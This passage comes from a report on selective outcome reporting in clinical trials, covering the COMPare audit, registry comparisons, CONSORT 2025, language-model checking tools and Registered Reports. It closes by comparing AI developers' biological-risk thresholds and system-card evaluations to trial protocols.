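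The figures for individual journals partly reflect which documents the team could find. NEJM published protocols with its articles, and protocols usually list more outcomes than registry entries do. Its trials had 18 planned secondary outcomes each, compared with 9 in *The Lancet*, so its authors had more to leave out. A journal that publishes protocols therefore exposes its authors to a stricter check. The *BMJ* percentages are based on three trials and mean very little.

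The journals published 23 of the 58 letters (40%). *Annals* and the *BMJ* put letters online immediately, *The Lancet* took 150 days on average, and *NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters sent to them. Only one of the 58 letters, about REEACT, a trial in the *BMJ* of computerised therapy for depression, led to a formal correction of an article's outcomes.

### The editors' objections

The *Annals* editors objected to checking articles against registry entries, which they described as often outdated, vague or wrong, and preferred to use protocols. The Oxford team also preferred protocols, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public one from before the trial began. For one trial, the journal had stated that the protocol was available on request, but when the team requested it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected the statement and soon began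 requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

The editors were right about the quality of registry entries. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026), human raters examined 538 outcomes registered before the trials began and judged 87% of them incompletely defined. But investigators write those entries themselves, and readers can't settle a dispute with a protocol they can't see. The objection does limit what COMPare proved, because if a confidential protocol matched the article, the investigators may have done nothing worse than fill in the registry carelessly.

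*JAMA* argued that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. This is a weak reply because registry staff have no control over what a journal prints, and *JAMA* belongs to the committee that made registration a condition of publication.

The *Annals* editors also wrote that investigators sometimes find that their planned outcomes were poor, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is true, but COMPare allowed for this by accepting every change that trial authors declared.

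NEJM gave several reasons in correspondence that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues reproduced in a blog post. The journal was on the list of CONSORT endorsers, but a deputy editor wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". He added that there was no space for every secondary outcome and that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry entry and the protocol.

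The argument about space has some force for the printed page. The 22 NEJM articles left out 214 planned secondary outcomes and added 63 undeclared new ones, so dropping the new ones would have made room for fewer than a third of those missing. But the journal also publishes online appendices, and COMPare counted outcomes in an appendix as reported. It is unrealistic to expect readers to check for themselves when trained researchers needed up to seven hours for one article.

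NEJM later sent the same reply to several letters, saying its editors had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that required a correction. The COMPare team could not refute this, because it had not examined whether the changes made treatments look better, and NEJM authors had reported all but one of their primary outcomes correctly. But the editors did not discuss any particular outcome, so readers could not judge their assessment either.

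### The trialists' objections

Twenty teams of trialists replied to the 23 published letters, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies in a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy, six of them with caveats or further mistakes about the rules. Three teams thought their error was not updating the registry, but an update would only have hidden the switch from anyone who did not look in the archive.

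The investigators of PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, had a better argument. They replied that they had published their SAP and registered every outcome in the article before they locked the data and broke the blind. Goldacre and colleagues answered that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after the trial begins. Because COMPare's cut-off is the start of the trial, it catches harmless changes made while a trial is still blinded as well as suspect ones. But the PATHWAY-2 team had registered different outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither set matched its protocol of June 2015. A sentence in the article giving the dates and reasons would have shown readers that the changes were innocent, as the dates in the remdesivir report did.

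Some authors blamed word limits. In a breast cancer trial in *The Lancet*, they gave this reason for not fully describing two of their three primary outcomes, but the same article included 16 outcomes they had not planned.

Another dispute concerned time points. Goldacre and colleagues counted 21 undeclared outcomes in one *BMJ* trial because it reported depression and anxiety scores at baseline and at six later dates, none of which had been specified. The trial's authors thought that counting each date separately exaggerated the problem. Their objection to the totals is fair, because that one trial supplied 21 of the 25 undeclared outcomes in the *BMJ*, and reporting a scale at every visit hides less than reporting only the best visit. For a primary outcome, though, each date should be counted separately, because the choice of date can decide whether the trial succeeds.

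A trialist commenting on Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response*, an interview with Goldacre, thought the project would suppress unexpected discoveries and asked whether Goldacre would have objected to Alexander Fleming's report on penicillin. Goldacre answered that authors may report anything they like if they label new outcomes as new. The objection fails because labeling a discovery as new does not stop anyone from publishing it.

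### Errors and changes in COMPare itself

Critics found two coding errors, in which COMPare had marked an outcome as missing although the trial's authors had mentioned it in the text in different words. Goldacre and colleagues acknowledged both and calculated an error rate of 0.26%, or 2 of the 756 discrepancies they had identified. NEJM also gave journalists a list of nine supposed errors in two assessments, and the team rejected all nine. One came from confusing the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

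The true error rate is probably higher than 0.26%. Two journals refused all the letters, so 31 of the 58 trials had no published criticism for their authors to answer. Authors also had a strong reason to point out discrepancies that COMPare had wrongly reported, but none to point out ones it had missed. Still, COMPare published every data sheet, so hostile readers could check the work, and they found few errors.

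COMPare also departed from its own plan. At the end of the study, the team added two outcomes. The first was how many trials had a discrepancy on a primary outcome, which allowed comparison with other audits. The second was how many had a public protocol from before the trial, which the team added because editors had called protocols more reliable. Adding an outcome after hearing the objection it helps to answer would look suspicious if the team hadn't disclosed it. Goldacre and colleagues declared both additions and gave their reasons, so they reported them correctly by their own rules.

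### Why audits give such different rates

Other auditors have mostly examined only primary outcomes. The table gives the share of trials whose published primary outcomes differed from the plan.

| Audit | Plan that the auditors used | Sample | Share with a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and others, 2004 | Protocols approved by Danish ethics committees | 102 trials | 62% |
| Mathieu and others, 2009 | Registry entries made before the trial ended | 147 trials | 31% |
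| Systematic review, 2015 | Varied | 27 audits | 31% (median) |
| Goldacre and colleagues, 2019 | Last protocol or registry entry from before the trial | 67 trials | 19% (missing outcomes) |
| Gastroenterology, 2024 | First registry entry | 285 trials | 27% |
| Malaria, 2024 | Registry entry, including late ones | 466 articles | 48% |
| Transfusion medicine, 2026 | Final registry entry | 45 trials | 18% |

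The three most recent studies are *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (Pool, Ruiz del Portal Luyten and colleagues, 2024), and *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (Jerčić Martinić-Cezar, Pranić and colleagues, 2026). Prieto and colleagues also cite a 2017 audit that found outcome switching in 39 of 216 cancer trials (18%).

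Much of the variation comes from which version of the plan auditors use. Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and colleagues compared articles with the final registry entry and found a mismatch in 8 of 45 trials. They also found that sponsors had changed the primary outcome between the first and final entries in 49 of 57 trials (86%). Many of those changes probably only added detail, but an auditor who uses the final entry will miss a switched outcome if the sponsor changed it in both the registry and the article.

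Late registration, which lets investigators fit the entry to the article, has a similar effect. In the 2015 review, the median share of trials with a discrepancy was 31% across all 27 audits, but 41% in the audits that used only outcomes registered in advance. The pattern did not hold in the gastroenterology audit, where 34% of the late-registered trials had a discrepancy, compared with 25% of the others, although that difference could be due to chance.

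Auditors also disagree about what to count. The most common discrepancy in Shang and colleagues' audit was a different time of measurement (32 of 76 trials), so an audit that ignored timing would have produced a much lower rate. Goldacre and colleagues did not count declared changes as discrepancies. Pool and colleagues chose not to consider the reasons for changes, and they counted articles instead of trials. If investigators published their main results in one article and a follow-up analysis in another, the second might not mention the registered primary outcome, which may help to explain the high figure for malaria. Pool and colleagues did not name the articles, to protect the researchers' reputations, so outsiders cannot check this explanation.

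Vague plans lower the rate of discrepancies, because almost any article is consistent with them. This may be one reason Chan and colleagues found the highest rate in the table, since they had full protocols approved by ethics committees. When they asked the investigators about unreported outcomes, 42 of the 49 who replied said there were none, despite evidence to the contrary in the protocols or articles.

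Discrepancies are evidence of bias only if they tend to favour positive results. Mathieu and colleagues could judge this for 23 trials, and in 19 of them the change favoured a statistically significant result. The 2015 review found the same tendency in half of the trials that could be assessed. Shang and colleagues put the share at 32 of 56, but they assumed that a primary outcome missing from an article had not been significant, so part of their result follows from that assumption. Their categories are also hard to reconcile. They list 4 trials with a new primary outcome but 13 in which a new significant primary outcome favoured the authors, which makes sense only if the 13 include changes of timing. None of the 76 articles with discrepancies explained the change.

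### What authors must declare under CONSORT 2025

Under the April 2025 edition of CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomized trials, authors must now give the date of registration as well as the registry and number, and state where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. The 2010 edition covered access to the protocol but did not mention the analysis plan.

For each primary and secondary outcome, authors must report the same four elements that Prieto and colleagues recommend for the plan, so a reader can now compare the report with the plan element by element. Authors must also report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they did not prespecify. Under this rule, Keller and his co-authors would have had to state that the four added measures in Study 329 were not in the protocol and explain why they added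 them.

The new wording leaves less room for the misunderstandings that COMPare encountered, but CONSORT cannot enforce it. Goldacre and colleagues suggested separating journals that endorse the checklist in spirit from those that enforce it, or accrediting journals that comply. Authors' claims to have followed the checklist are weak evidence that they did. Shang and colleagues found primary-outcome discrepancies in 10 of the 47 trials whose authors said they had used CONSORT (21%) and in 66 of the other 238 (28%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

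### Checking with language models

Seven hours of expert work per article is too much for most journals, but Goldacre and colleagues expected editors to need less time because they can ask authors to resolve apparent discrepancies. Language models (AI systems that process text) might reduce the work enough for journals to check every submission, and researchers have begun to measure how often the models make mistakes.

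Ying and colleagues built a system on three OpenAI models and tested it on 150 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. The models extracted the elements of each outcome from the last registry entry before the trial and from the latest entry, which included the results, then matched the outcomes across the two versions and compared their elements. Two human raters checked the output against the registry text.

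| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching an outcome to its counterpart | 821 of 829 correct (99.0%) |
| Spotting a planned outcome that had disappeared | 195 of 203 (96.1%) |
| Spotting an added outcome | 422 of 431 (97.9%) |
| Spotting a change of rank, such as primary to secondary | 100% |
| Spotting any change in a definition | 97% of changes found; 95% of alarms correct |

The cost was between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model. One model took 96 seconds per trial, and a human took about 27 minutes to check its answers.

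The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks because 689 of the 821 matched outcomes had changed in some way, often just by becoming more complete, so most alarms were bound to be correct. The published rates imply that the system also raised false alarms on about 35 of the 132 unchanged outcomes, or roughly one in four. At the same rates, if only a fifth of outcomes had changed, about half the alarms would be false. The figures for missing, added and re-ranked outcomes, which matter most for outcome switching, don't have this problem.

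The test also had two acknowledged weaknesses. The raters saw a model's answer and reasoning while they judged, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. And both documents came from the same registry, where each outcome has its own labelled field. In a journal article, the definition of an outcome may be spread over the methods, a table and a footnote, and the system has not been tested on text like that.

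The results were weaker when researchers took the wording from articles. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, gave small open models 2,496 pairs of outcomes, each with a planned primary outcome and a reported outcome, and asked whether they matched. The best combination, a majority vote of three models, was right 90% of the time, while always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time. The vote wrongly rejected 21% of the true matches and accepted about 7% of the mismatches. In an audit, the wrongly rejected matches would look like switched outcomes. About one in ten of the models' written explanations contained invented material.

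Those models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and larger ones would probably do better. Some errors came from missing domain knowledge, since matching GDS scores to "a reduction in depression" requires knowing that the scores measure depression. Others came from partial reporting, where the models counted a report of pain alone as a match for a plan to measure both pain and knee movement. The researchers reduced that error by telling the models to require every component, but this made one model miss two-thirds of the true matches.

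Language models can also assess an article against the whole CONSORT checklist. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) compared how three commercial models scored 20 immunology trials on 37 points. An editor who relied on one model would not know whether another would have passed the same article.

RegCheck, developed by Jamie Cummins at the University of Bern, comes closest to automating what COMPare did by hand. In *Transparency in clinical trials*, an interview in the university magazine uniAKTUELL, Cummins explained that it helps researchers check whether a published paper matches the original study plan. The software is free and open source, according to *RegCheck* (2026), so a journal or a critic can run it without the authors' permission. A person still has to decide whether a mismatch is a switched outcome,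 a clumsy paraphrase or a sensible amendment that the authors forgot to mention.

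## How much registration and analysis plans have reduced selective reporting

COMPare and the other audits counted mismatches between plans and articles. A low count could mean that investigators have stopped choosing outcomes to suit the data, or only that they write vaguer plans. Changes in trial results are a more direct test. If registration and analysis plans reduce selective reporting, published trials should report fewer and smaller benefits, and fewer of their p-values should fall just below 0.05.

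### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined trials that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH, funded between 1970 and 2012. They included every trial of a drug or dietary supplement that had direct costs above $500,000 a year and whose primary outcome was heart disease, its risk factors or death. Investigators publish nearly all trials of this size, so unpublished trials can't have distorted the findings much. Kaplan and Irvin recalculated each trial's result in the same way.

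| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |
| All trials | 30 | 25 |

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Investigators registered all 25 of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the 30 earlier ones. The difference between the two groups in the share of trials that found a benefit would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.0005).

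The later trials also show how selective reporting could have produced the earlier figure. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to present any significant result as the main finding, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, close to the 57% from before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could not show that the earlier investigators had done this, although 7 of the 30 earlier papers named no primary outcome.

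The comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000, because none of the earlier trials were registered and all of the later ones were. A trial also counted as registered as long as its entry existed before publication. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded in the 1990s, so many of them must have been under way before their investigators could register them.

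Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. Harder comparisons are an unlikely explanation, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. A shortage of promising new drugs is also doubtful, because nearly all the trials tested treatments the FDA had already approved. They took better standard care more seriously, because an additional drug can prevent less when patients in both groups already get effective treatment.

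The figures for deaths from any cause give that explanation some support. Of the 24 earlier trials that reported deaths, 5 found a significant reduction, compared with at most 1 of the 25 later ones. Investigators can hardly redefine death, so better reporting is unlikely to explain this change. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the treatments were adding less benefit.

A shift towards harder outcomes, such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths, may have contributed too. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones used a stand-in for illness, such as blood pressure or artery width, as the primary outcome. This shift can't be the whole explanation, because among the trials that measured harder outcomes, the share with a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

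Null results are common in very large trials anyway. Of the 120 trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 (just over a quarter) found a significant primary result in favour of the treatment. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall in positive results among the heart trials, but Kaplan and Irvin were right not to call it the cause.

### Registered and unregistered trials from the same years

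Comparing trials from the same period keeps other changes over time from being mistaken for effects of registration. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, examined 1,122 randomised trials published in medical journals in December 2012. Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, examined 486 trials from ten leading American specialty journals and could classify the results of 425 as favourable or unfavourable. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* did the same for 169 acupuncture trials.

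| Sample | Positive primary result, registered | Positive primary result, unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| All journals, December 2012 | 309 of 593 (52%) | 322 of 529 (61%) |
| Ten specialty journals, 2010–2015 | 251 of 390 (64%) | 31 of 35 (89%) |
| Acupuncture | 58 of 110 (53%) | 33 of 59 (56%) |

All three differences are in the same direction, but their sizes vary widely. The acupuncture difference could easily be chance. The specialty-journal difference is the largest, but it is based on 35 unregistered trials, and a third of the unregistered trials in the whole sample came from one neurology journal. In the 2012 sample, which is by far the largest, Odutayo and colleagues found that registered trials were 13% less likely to report a positive result (95% confidence interval 2% to 22%) after adjusting for the trials' size, funding and methods. They interpreted this as little evidence of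 a difference.

*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered and unregistered cancer drug trials were about equally likely to favour the new drug. But the researchers planned their sample of 137 reports to detect a 25-point gap (50% versus 75%), so they could well have missed one as small as the nine points in the 2012 sample.

Counting positive results ignores how large the benefits are. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared effect sizes among 322 trials in 67 meta-analyses. They compared trials only within the same meta-analysis, which pools trials of the same question. They divided the odds ratio in trials registered late or not at all by the odds ratio in trials registered at the start. The ratio was 0.81, meaning that the late and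 unregistered trials showed larger benefits.

Suppose 20% of untreated patients have a heart attack and the trials registered at the start give an odds ratio of 0.80, so treatment lowers the risk to 16.7%. Multiplying that odds ratio by 0.81 gives 0.65 and a risk of 13.9%, which almost doubles the apparent benefit, from 3.3 to 6.1 percentage points. But the confidence interval for the 0.81 ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so the data are only just compatible with no difference.

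Even a clear difference between registered and unregistered trials would not show that registration caused it. Among the 322 trials, the median number of patients was 242 in those registered at the start and 87 in those never registered. Small trials tend to exaggerate benefits whether or not they are registered, because they reach statistical significance only when the observed effect is large. Careful teams may also be more likely to register. In *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, which covers exercise after knee replacement, the trials registered in advance had smaller effects, but they also had generally better methods and reported drop-outs and harms more often. Funding could instead hide an effect of registration, because companies register more reliably than universities and also tend to report more favourable results.

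In the 2012 sample, late registration was associated with almost the same reduction in positive results as early registration (12% and 13%). In the specialty journals, 64% of the trials registered before the first primary results could have come in were positive. The published totals imply that 42 of the 61 registered later were positive, or 69%, which is a small difference. If registration works by constraining investigators, registering after the data have begun to arrive should do little good. Much of the gap between registered and unregistered trials therefore probably reflects the kind of team that registers at all.

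Prieto and colleagues describe more direct evidence from a 2019 study of 389 trials, a third of which had at least one change to the registered primary outcome. The trials with changes reported larger effects than the others. Registration let the study's researchers find the changes, though it had not prevented them.

### Economics trials and the significance line

Economists also run randomised trials, for example of cash grants or teaching methods, and the American Economic Association has run a registry for them since 2013. Researchers who register a trial can attach a pre-analysis plan, the economists' name for an SAP, but are not required to, and about half do. This allows a comparison of registration alone with registration plus a plan, which is difficult in medicine.

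Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. In 83 of the articles, the researchers had registered before the trial ended, and 44 of those also had a pre-analysis plan.

They converted each result to a z-value, for which the 5% significance threshold is 1.96. If nobody selects results, z-values should thin out smoothly as they get larger, with no jump at 1.96. A surplus just above the threshold and a shortage just below it suggest that researchers reworked their analyses until they crossed it, or that journals rejected papers that fell short. Leaving out the drop-outs moved the invented trial's result across the threshold in this way.

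Their main test, a caliper test, took the 3,870 z-values between 1.46 and 2.46 and compared the share above the significance threshold across groups of articles. The share was about 2 percentage points lower in registered trials, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45). Among registered trials, the share was about 10 points lower in those with a pre-analysis plan, and this difference was statistically significant in four of the five versions of the test.

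A second method estimates how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one. A ratio of 1 would mean that significance made no difference.

| Economics trials | Articles | Relative chance of publication for a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered before the trial ended | 231 | 1.67 |
| Registered | 83 | 1.65 |
| Registered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 |
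| Registered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |

The obvious explanation is that a registration without an analysis plan commits researchers to very little. About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes missing from the registration, and some registrations listed only broad outcomes such as "health outcomes".

There are several reasons for caution. Trials with a plan did better than registered trials without one, but not significantly better than unregistered trials. Registering without a plan seems unlikely to make selection worse, so the groups probably differ in other ways. The advantage also disappeared at the looser 10% significance level. Brodeur and colleagues did not include the comparison of plans in their own pre-analysis plan, and they described it as exploratory. Caliper tests detect only results moved just past the significance threshold, and miss weak results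 turned into very strong ones. Economics trials also showed only modest bunching already, so there was little for registration to reduce.

Brodeur and colleagues cite two studies of registration in medicine. Fang and Humphreys found no change in p-values near the significance cut-offs after medical journals began requiring registration, but Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias, the tendency of drugs to look better in trials that their makers pay for.

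### Accepting a study before its results exist

Ordinary registration makes selective reporting easier to detect, but investigators still have the same reason to want a positive result. Registered Reports, a type of journal article that began in psychology in 2013, are meant to remove that reason too. Researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if the journal is satisfied, it promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers later check the finished article against the plan but cannot reject it because of the results. Researchers can include other analyses if they label them as unplanned.

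A journal that accepts a Registered Report promises to publish the study whatever the results, so researchers don't need to make a null finding look positive to get it published. This goes further than a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA promises only not to object to the design.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

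The choice of topics may explain part of this gap. Many early Registered Reports were replications, and researchers often choose to replicate findings that they doubt. Researchers may also send their riskiest ideas to a journal that has promised to publish the study even if it fails. If half the hypotheses in the Registered Reports were true and each study had an 85% chance of detecting a true one, about 44% of the studies would succeed, even if the researchers were no more honest than others.

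The 96% is much harder to explain in this way. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles had been true and every study had had an 80% chance of detecting it, a generous figure for psychology, only 80% of the studies would be expected to support their hypotheses. Counting partial support would raise that share a little. But unless psychologists almost always test true hypotheses with large enough studies, many negative results must have gone unpublished or been turned into positive ones before publication.

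*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) partly addressed the selection problem by matching each of 170 Registered Reports, from psychology, health and related fields, to two ordinary articles. The Registered Reports still had fewer supported hypotheses. The paper also compared 12 articles of each kind and found signs that researchers had written hypotheses after seeing the results in the ordinary articles, but not in the Registered Reports. That sample is too small for a firm conclusion, and matching can't correct for the possibility that more scrupulous researchers choose the format.

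### The critics' case

Some psychologists and philosophers of science think preregistration, as the practice is called outside medicine, gets more credit than it deserves. One of their arguments is that writing down a weak test in advance does not make it severe. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would very probably have shown a claim to be false had the claim been false. In the drop-out example, the sponsor could have written into the SAP that the analysis would exclude everyone who dropped out. The sponsor would then have followed the plan perfectly and still reported a statistically significant result from a biased comparison.

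This is correct, so a plan needs critics as well as a date. But a public plan helps people judge severity. With a plan, someone who reads a significant p-value knows whether the investigators ran one analysis or fifty, and can concentrate on whether the chosen analysis was a good one. If the plan is public early enough, a statistician can object to the exclusion before anybody knows whom it will favour.

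The critics also argue that preregistration does not improve weak theories and is unnecessary for strong ones. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915, and few physicists dismissed the evidence for being older than the theory. The evidence counted because the theory gave a single figure, with nothing to adjust.

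Few clinical hypotheses specify which outcome should change. The hypothesis that paroxetine helps depressed adolescents was compatible with success on any of the 27 outcomes in Study 329, and no theory of depression predicts which of them should improve. When theory leaves that much open, committing to an outcome in advance limits what can count as success. This doesn't improve the theory, and a field that preregisters many poorly motivated hypotheses will mainly learn that they are false. That is still useful to a drug regulator, who often needs to know whether a treatment works rather than why.

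A more practical objection is that writing a detailed plan takes time, which Brodeur and colleagues note is scarcer for junior researchers and poorer institutions. Preregistration can also mislead if readers treat a registration number as a sign of quality without looking at what the registration commits researchers to. The economics results suggest this worry is justified.

### Which features go with a difference

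Detail has the most direct support, from the 10-point gap in economics, but that gap is between studies with and without a plan, not between better and worse plans. When Brodeur and colleagues separated precise registrations from vague ones, they found no significant difference in bunching at the 5% significance threshold. Trials that had explained their sample size in advance showed less publication bias (1.38 against 1.77), but the caliper test did not show a difference.

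The argument for registering trials early is stronger than the evidence, since the medical comparisons show little difference between early and late registration. This may be partly because many late registrations come a few months into a long trial, when investigators have seen few results. In the specialty journals, the median delay was eight months.

Peer review before the results are known is associated with by far the largest difference. Registered Reports combine this review with a detailed plan, guaranteed publication and a second review that checks the article against the plan, so it is unclear which part matters most. Evidence on ordinary preregistration in psychology, which lacks the early review and the guarantee, is mixed. This suggests that registering a dated plan does not produce the difference on its own.

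The effect of having someone check that researchers follow their plans is the hardest to isolate. The economists' registry does not vet the plans it receives, and economics journals have no firm custom of making authors declare departures from them. By contrast, the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later heart trials through cooperative agreements, while investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. The funder's involvement could have prevented investigators from switching outcomes, but it came at about the same time as registration, and Kaplan and Irvin could not separate the two effects.

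Nearly all this evidence also comes from researchers who chose how much to commit to in advance. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the advantage of a full plan might disappear if journals or funders required plans, because researchers who write one only to satisfy a rule have an incentive to leave it vague.

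## How AI developers set biological-risk thresholds and judge results against them

An AI company's safety framework and its system cards correspond roughly to a trial's protocol and its published report. The company describes in the framework which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model has them, then reports its tests of a new model and its verdict in the system card. But a framework covers every model the company builds, whereas a protocol covers a single trial, so the company can rewrite a threshold between one model and the next, when it already knows how the last one scored.

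### What the thresholds say

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had replaced that version twice by the time the paper appeared on 20 July, so the Anthropic rows below follow its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. CB stands for chemical and biological, and CBRN adds radiological and nuclear.

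| Threshold | Whom the model would help | To do what | Has a model crossed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Yes, as a precaution, since Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need | No; latest verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) |
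| OpenAI, High | Novices | Create known biological or chemical threats | Yes, as a precaution, for GPT-5 (2025); OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as High |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | No; latest verdict in the comparison on GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No; latest verdict in the comparison on Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |

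Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are similar, since both concern known weapons and people with little training. Google DeepMind seems to have similar people in mind, but its threshold concerns expected harm, so applying it requires estimating how many people would try and how often they would succeed. Google DeepMind publishes no upper threshold.

OpenAI compares the help its model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with the help available in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a company from comparing each model only with its predecessor, which would make every step look small.

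No company states how much help from a model is enough to cross its threshold. Anterola and colleagues tried to supply a number by multiplying the attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm if it does. They split the probability of success into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplied the chances of getting through each. If a model raises the chance of getting through the planning stage from 20% to 80%, and the chance of getting through all the later stages is 1 in 1,000, the overall chance rises from 0.02% to 0.08%, four times as high but still tiny. A company that had promised to act on a "significant" increase could justify either acting or not acting on this one.

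Most existing tests cover stages where the main obstacle is knowledge. Evaluators have no agreed tests for some later stages, where the obstacle is physical work or hands-on skill. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biology is too limited to support a number.

Published ratings of these frameworks mostly record whether a feature is present. Anterola and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published safety policies, conditions for halting deployment in 9, and conditions for halting development in 8. Such counts include a threshold even if the company has worded it loosely.

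### What a score decides

Anthropic has published the most detail on how it reaches a decision from its evaluation results. It draws on automated tests, uplift trials, outside assessments and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Its specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, gives a "notable capability" mark for each automated biology test. A table compares the model's scores with those of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time.

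| What the test measures | Mark | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology project 1, start to finish | Above 0.80 | 0.77 (missed) | 0.81 |
| Long virology project 2, start to finish | Above 0.80 | 0.89 (passed) | 0.94 |
| Virology questions that include images (VCT) | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.470 (passed) | 0.574 |
| Designing DNA that gene-synthesis companies' safety checks would miss | 10 of 10 pathogens on at least one check | 7 (missed) | 0 |
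| Designing RNA sequences, best design | Top quarter of 57 human participants | 10.06 (missed) | 11.22 |
| Predicting how RNA sequences will perform | Top quarter of the same participants | 0.786 (passed) | 0.768 |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | 0.798 (passed) | 0.837 |

The miss by 0.03 on the first project made no difference to Anthropic's conclusion, which would presumably have been the same if the score had been 0.81. Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1, that the results were consistent with the model significantly helping people with basic training, and that it would apply strong safeguards, as it already does by default to new models at the public frontier. The policy allows a shorter analysis of whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place. The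 VCT mark no longer separates recent models, since Opus 4.8, its predecessor Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all scored more than twice the expert average.

Anthropic based its CB-2 verdict for Opus 4.8 on a comparison with Mythos Preview. In April, after red-teaming and uplift trials, it had judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, concluded that the model was no stronger than Mythos Preview, and reached the same verdict. On nine general tests of life-science ability, Opus 4.8 did better on one, tied on one and did worse on seven. Relying on the comparison is a sensible way to avoid expensive human testing, but any mistake in the first verdict carries over to the second. Non-inferiority trials have a similar weakness, because matching an old drug shows little about a new one if the old drug does not work.

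Two results contradicted the conclusion that Opus 4.8 was no stronger than Mythos Preview. In the DNA test, Opus 4.8 succeeded with seven pathogens and Mythos Preview with none. Anthropic said the grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. The company also said it does not rely on this test to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Opus 4.8 also did slightly better at predicting how RNA sequences would perform. In response, Anthropic added a score covering only the best 5% of sequences, reasoning that a developer would take only those forward. On this score, Opus 4.8 got −0.029, no better than chance, and Mythos Preview got 0.214.

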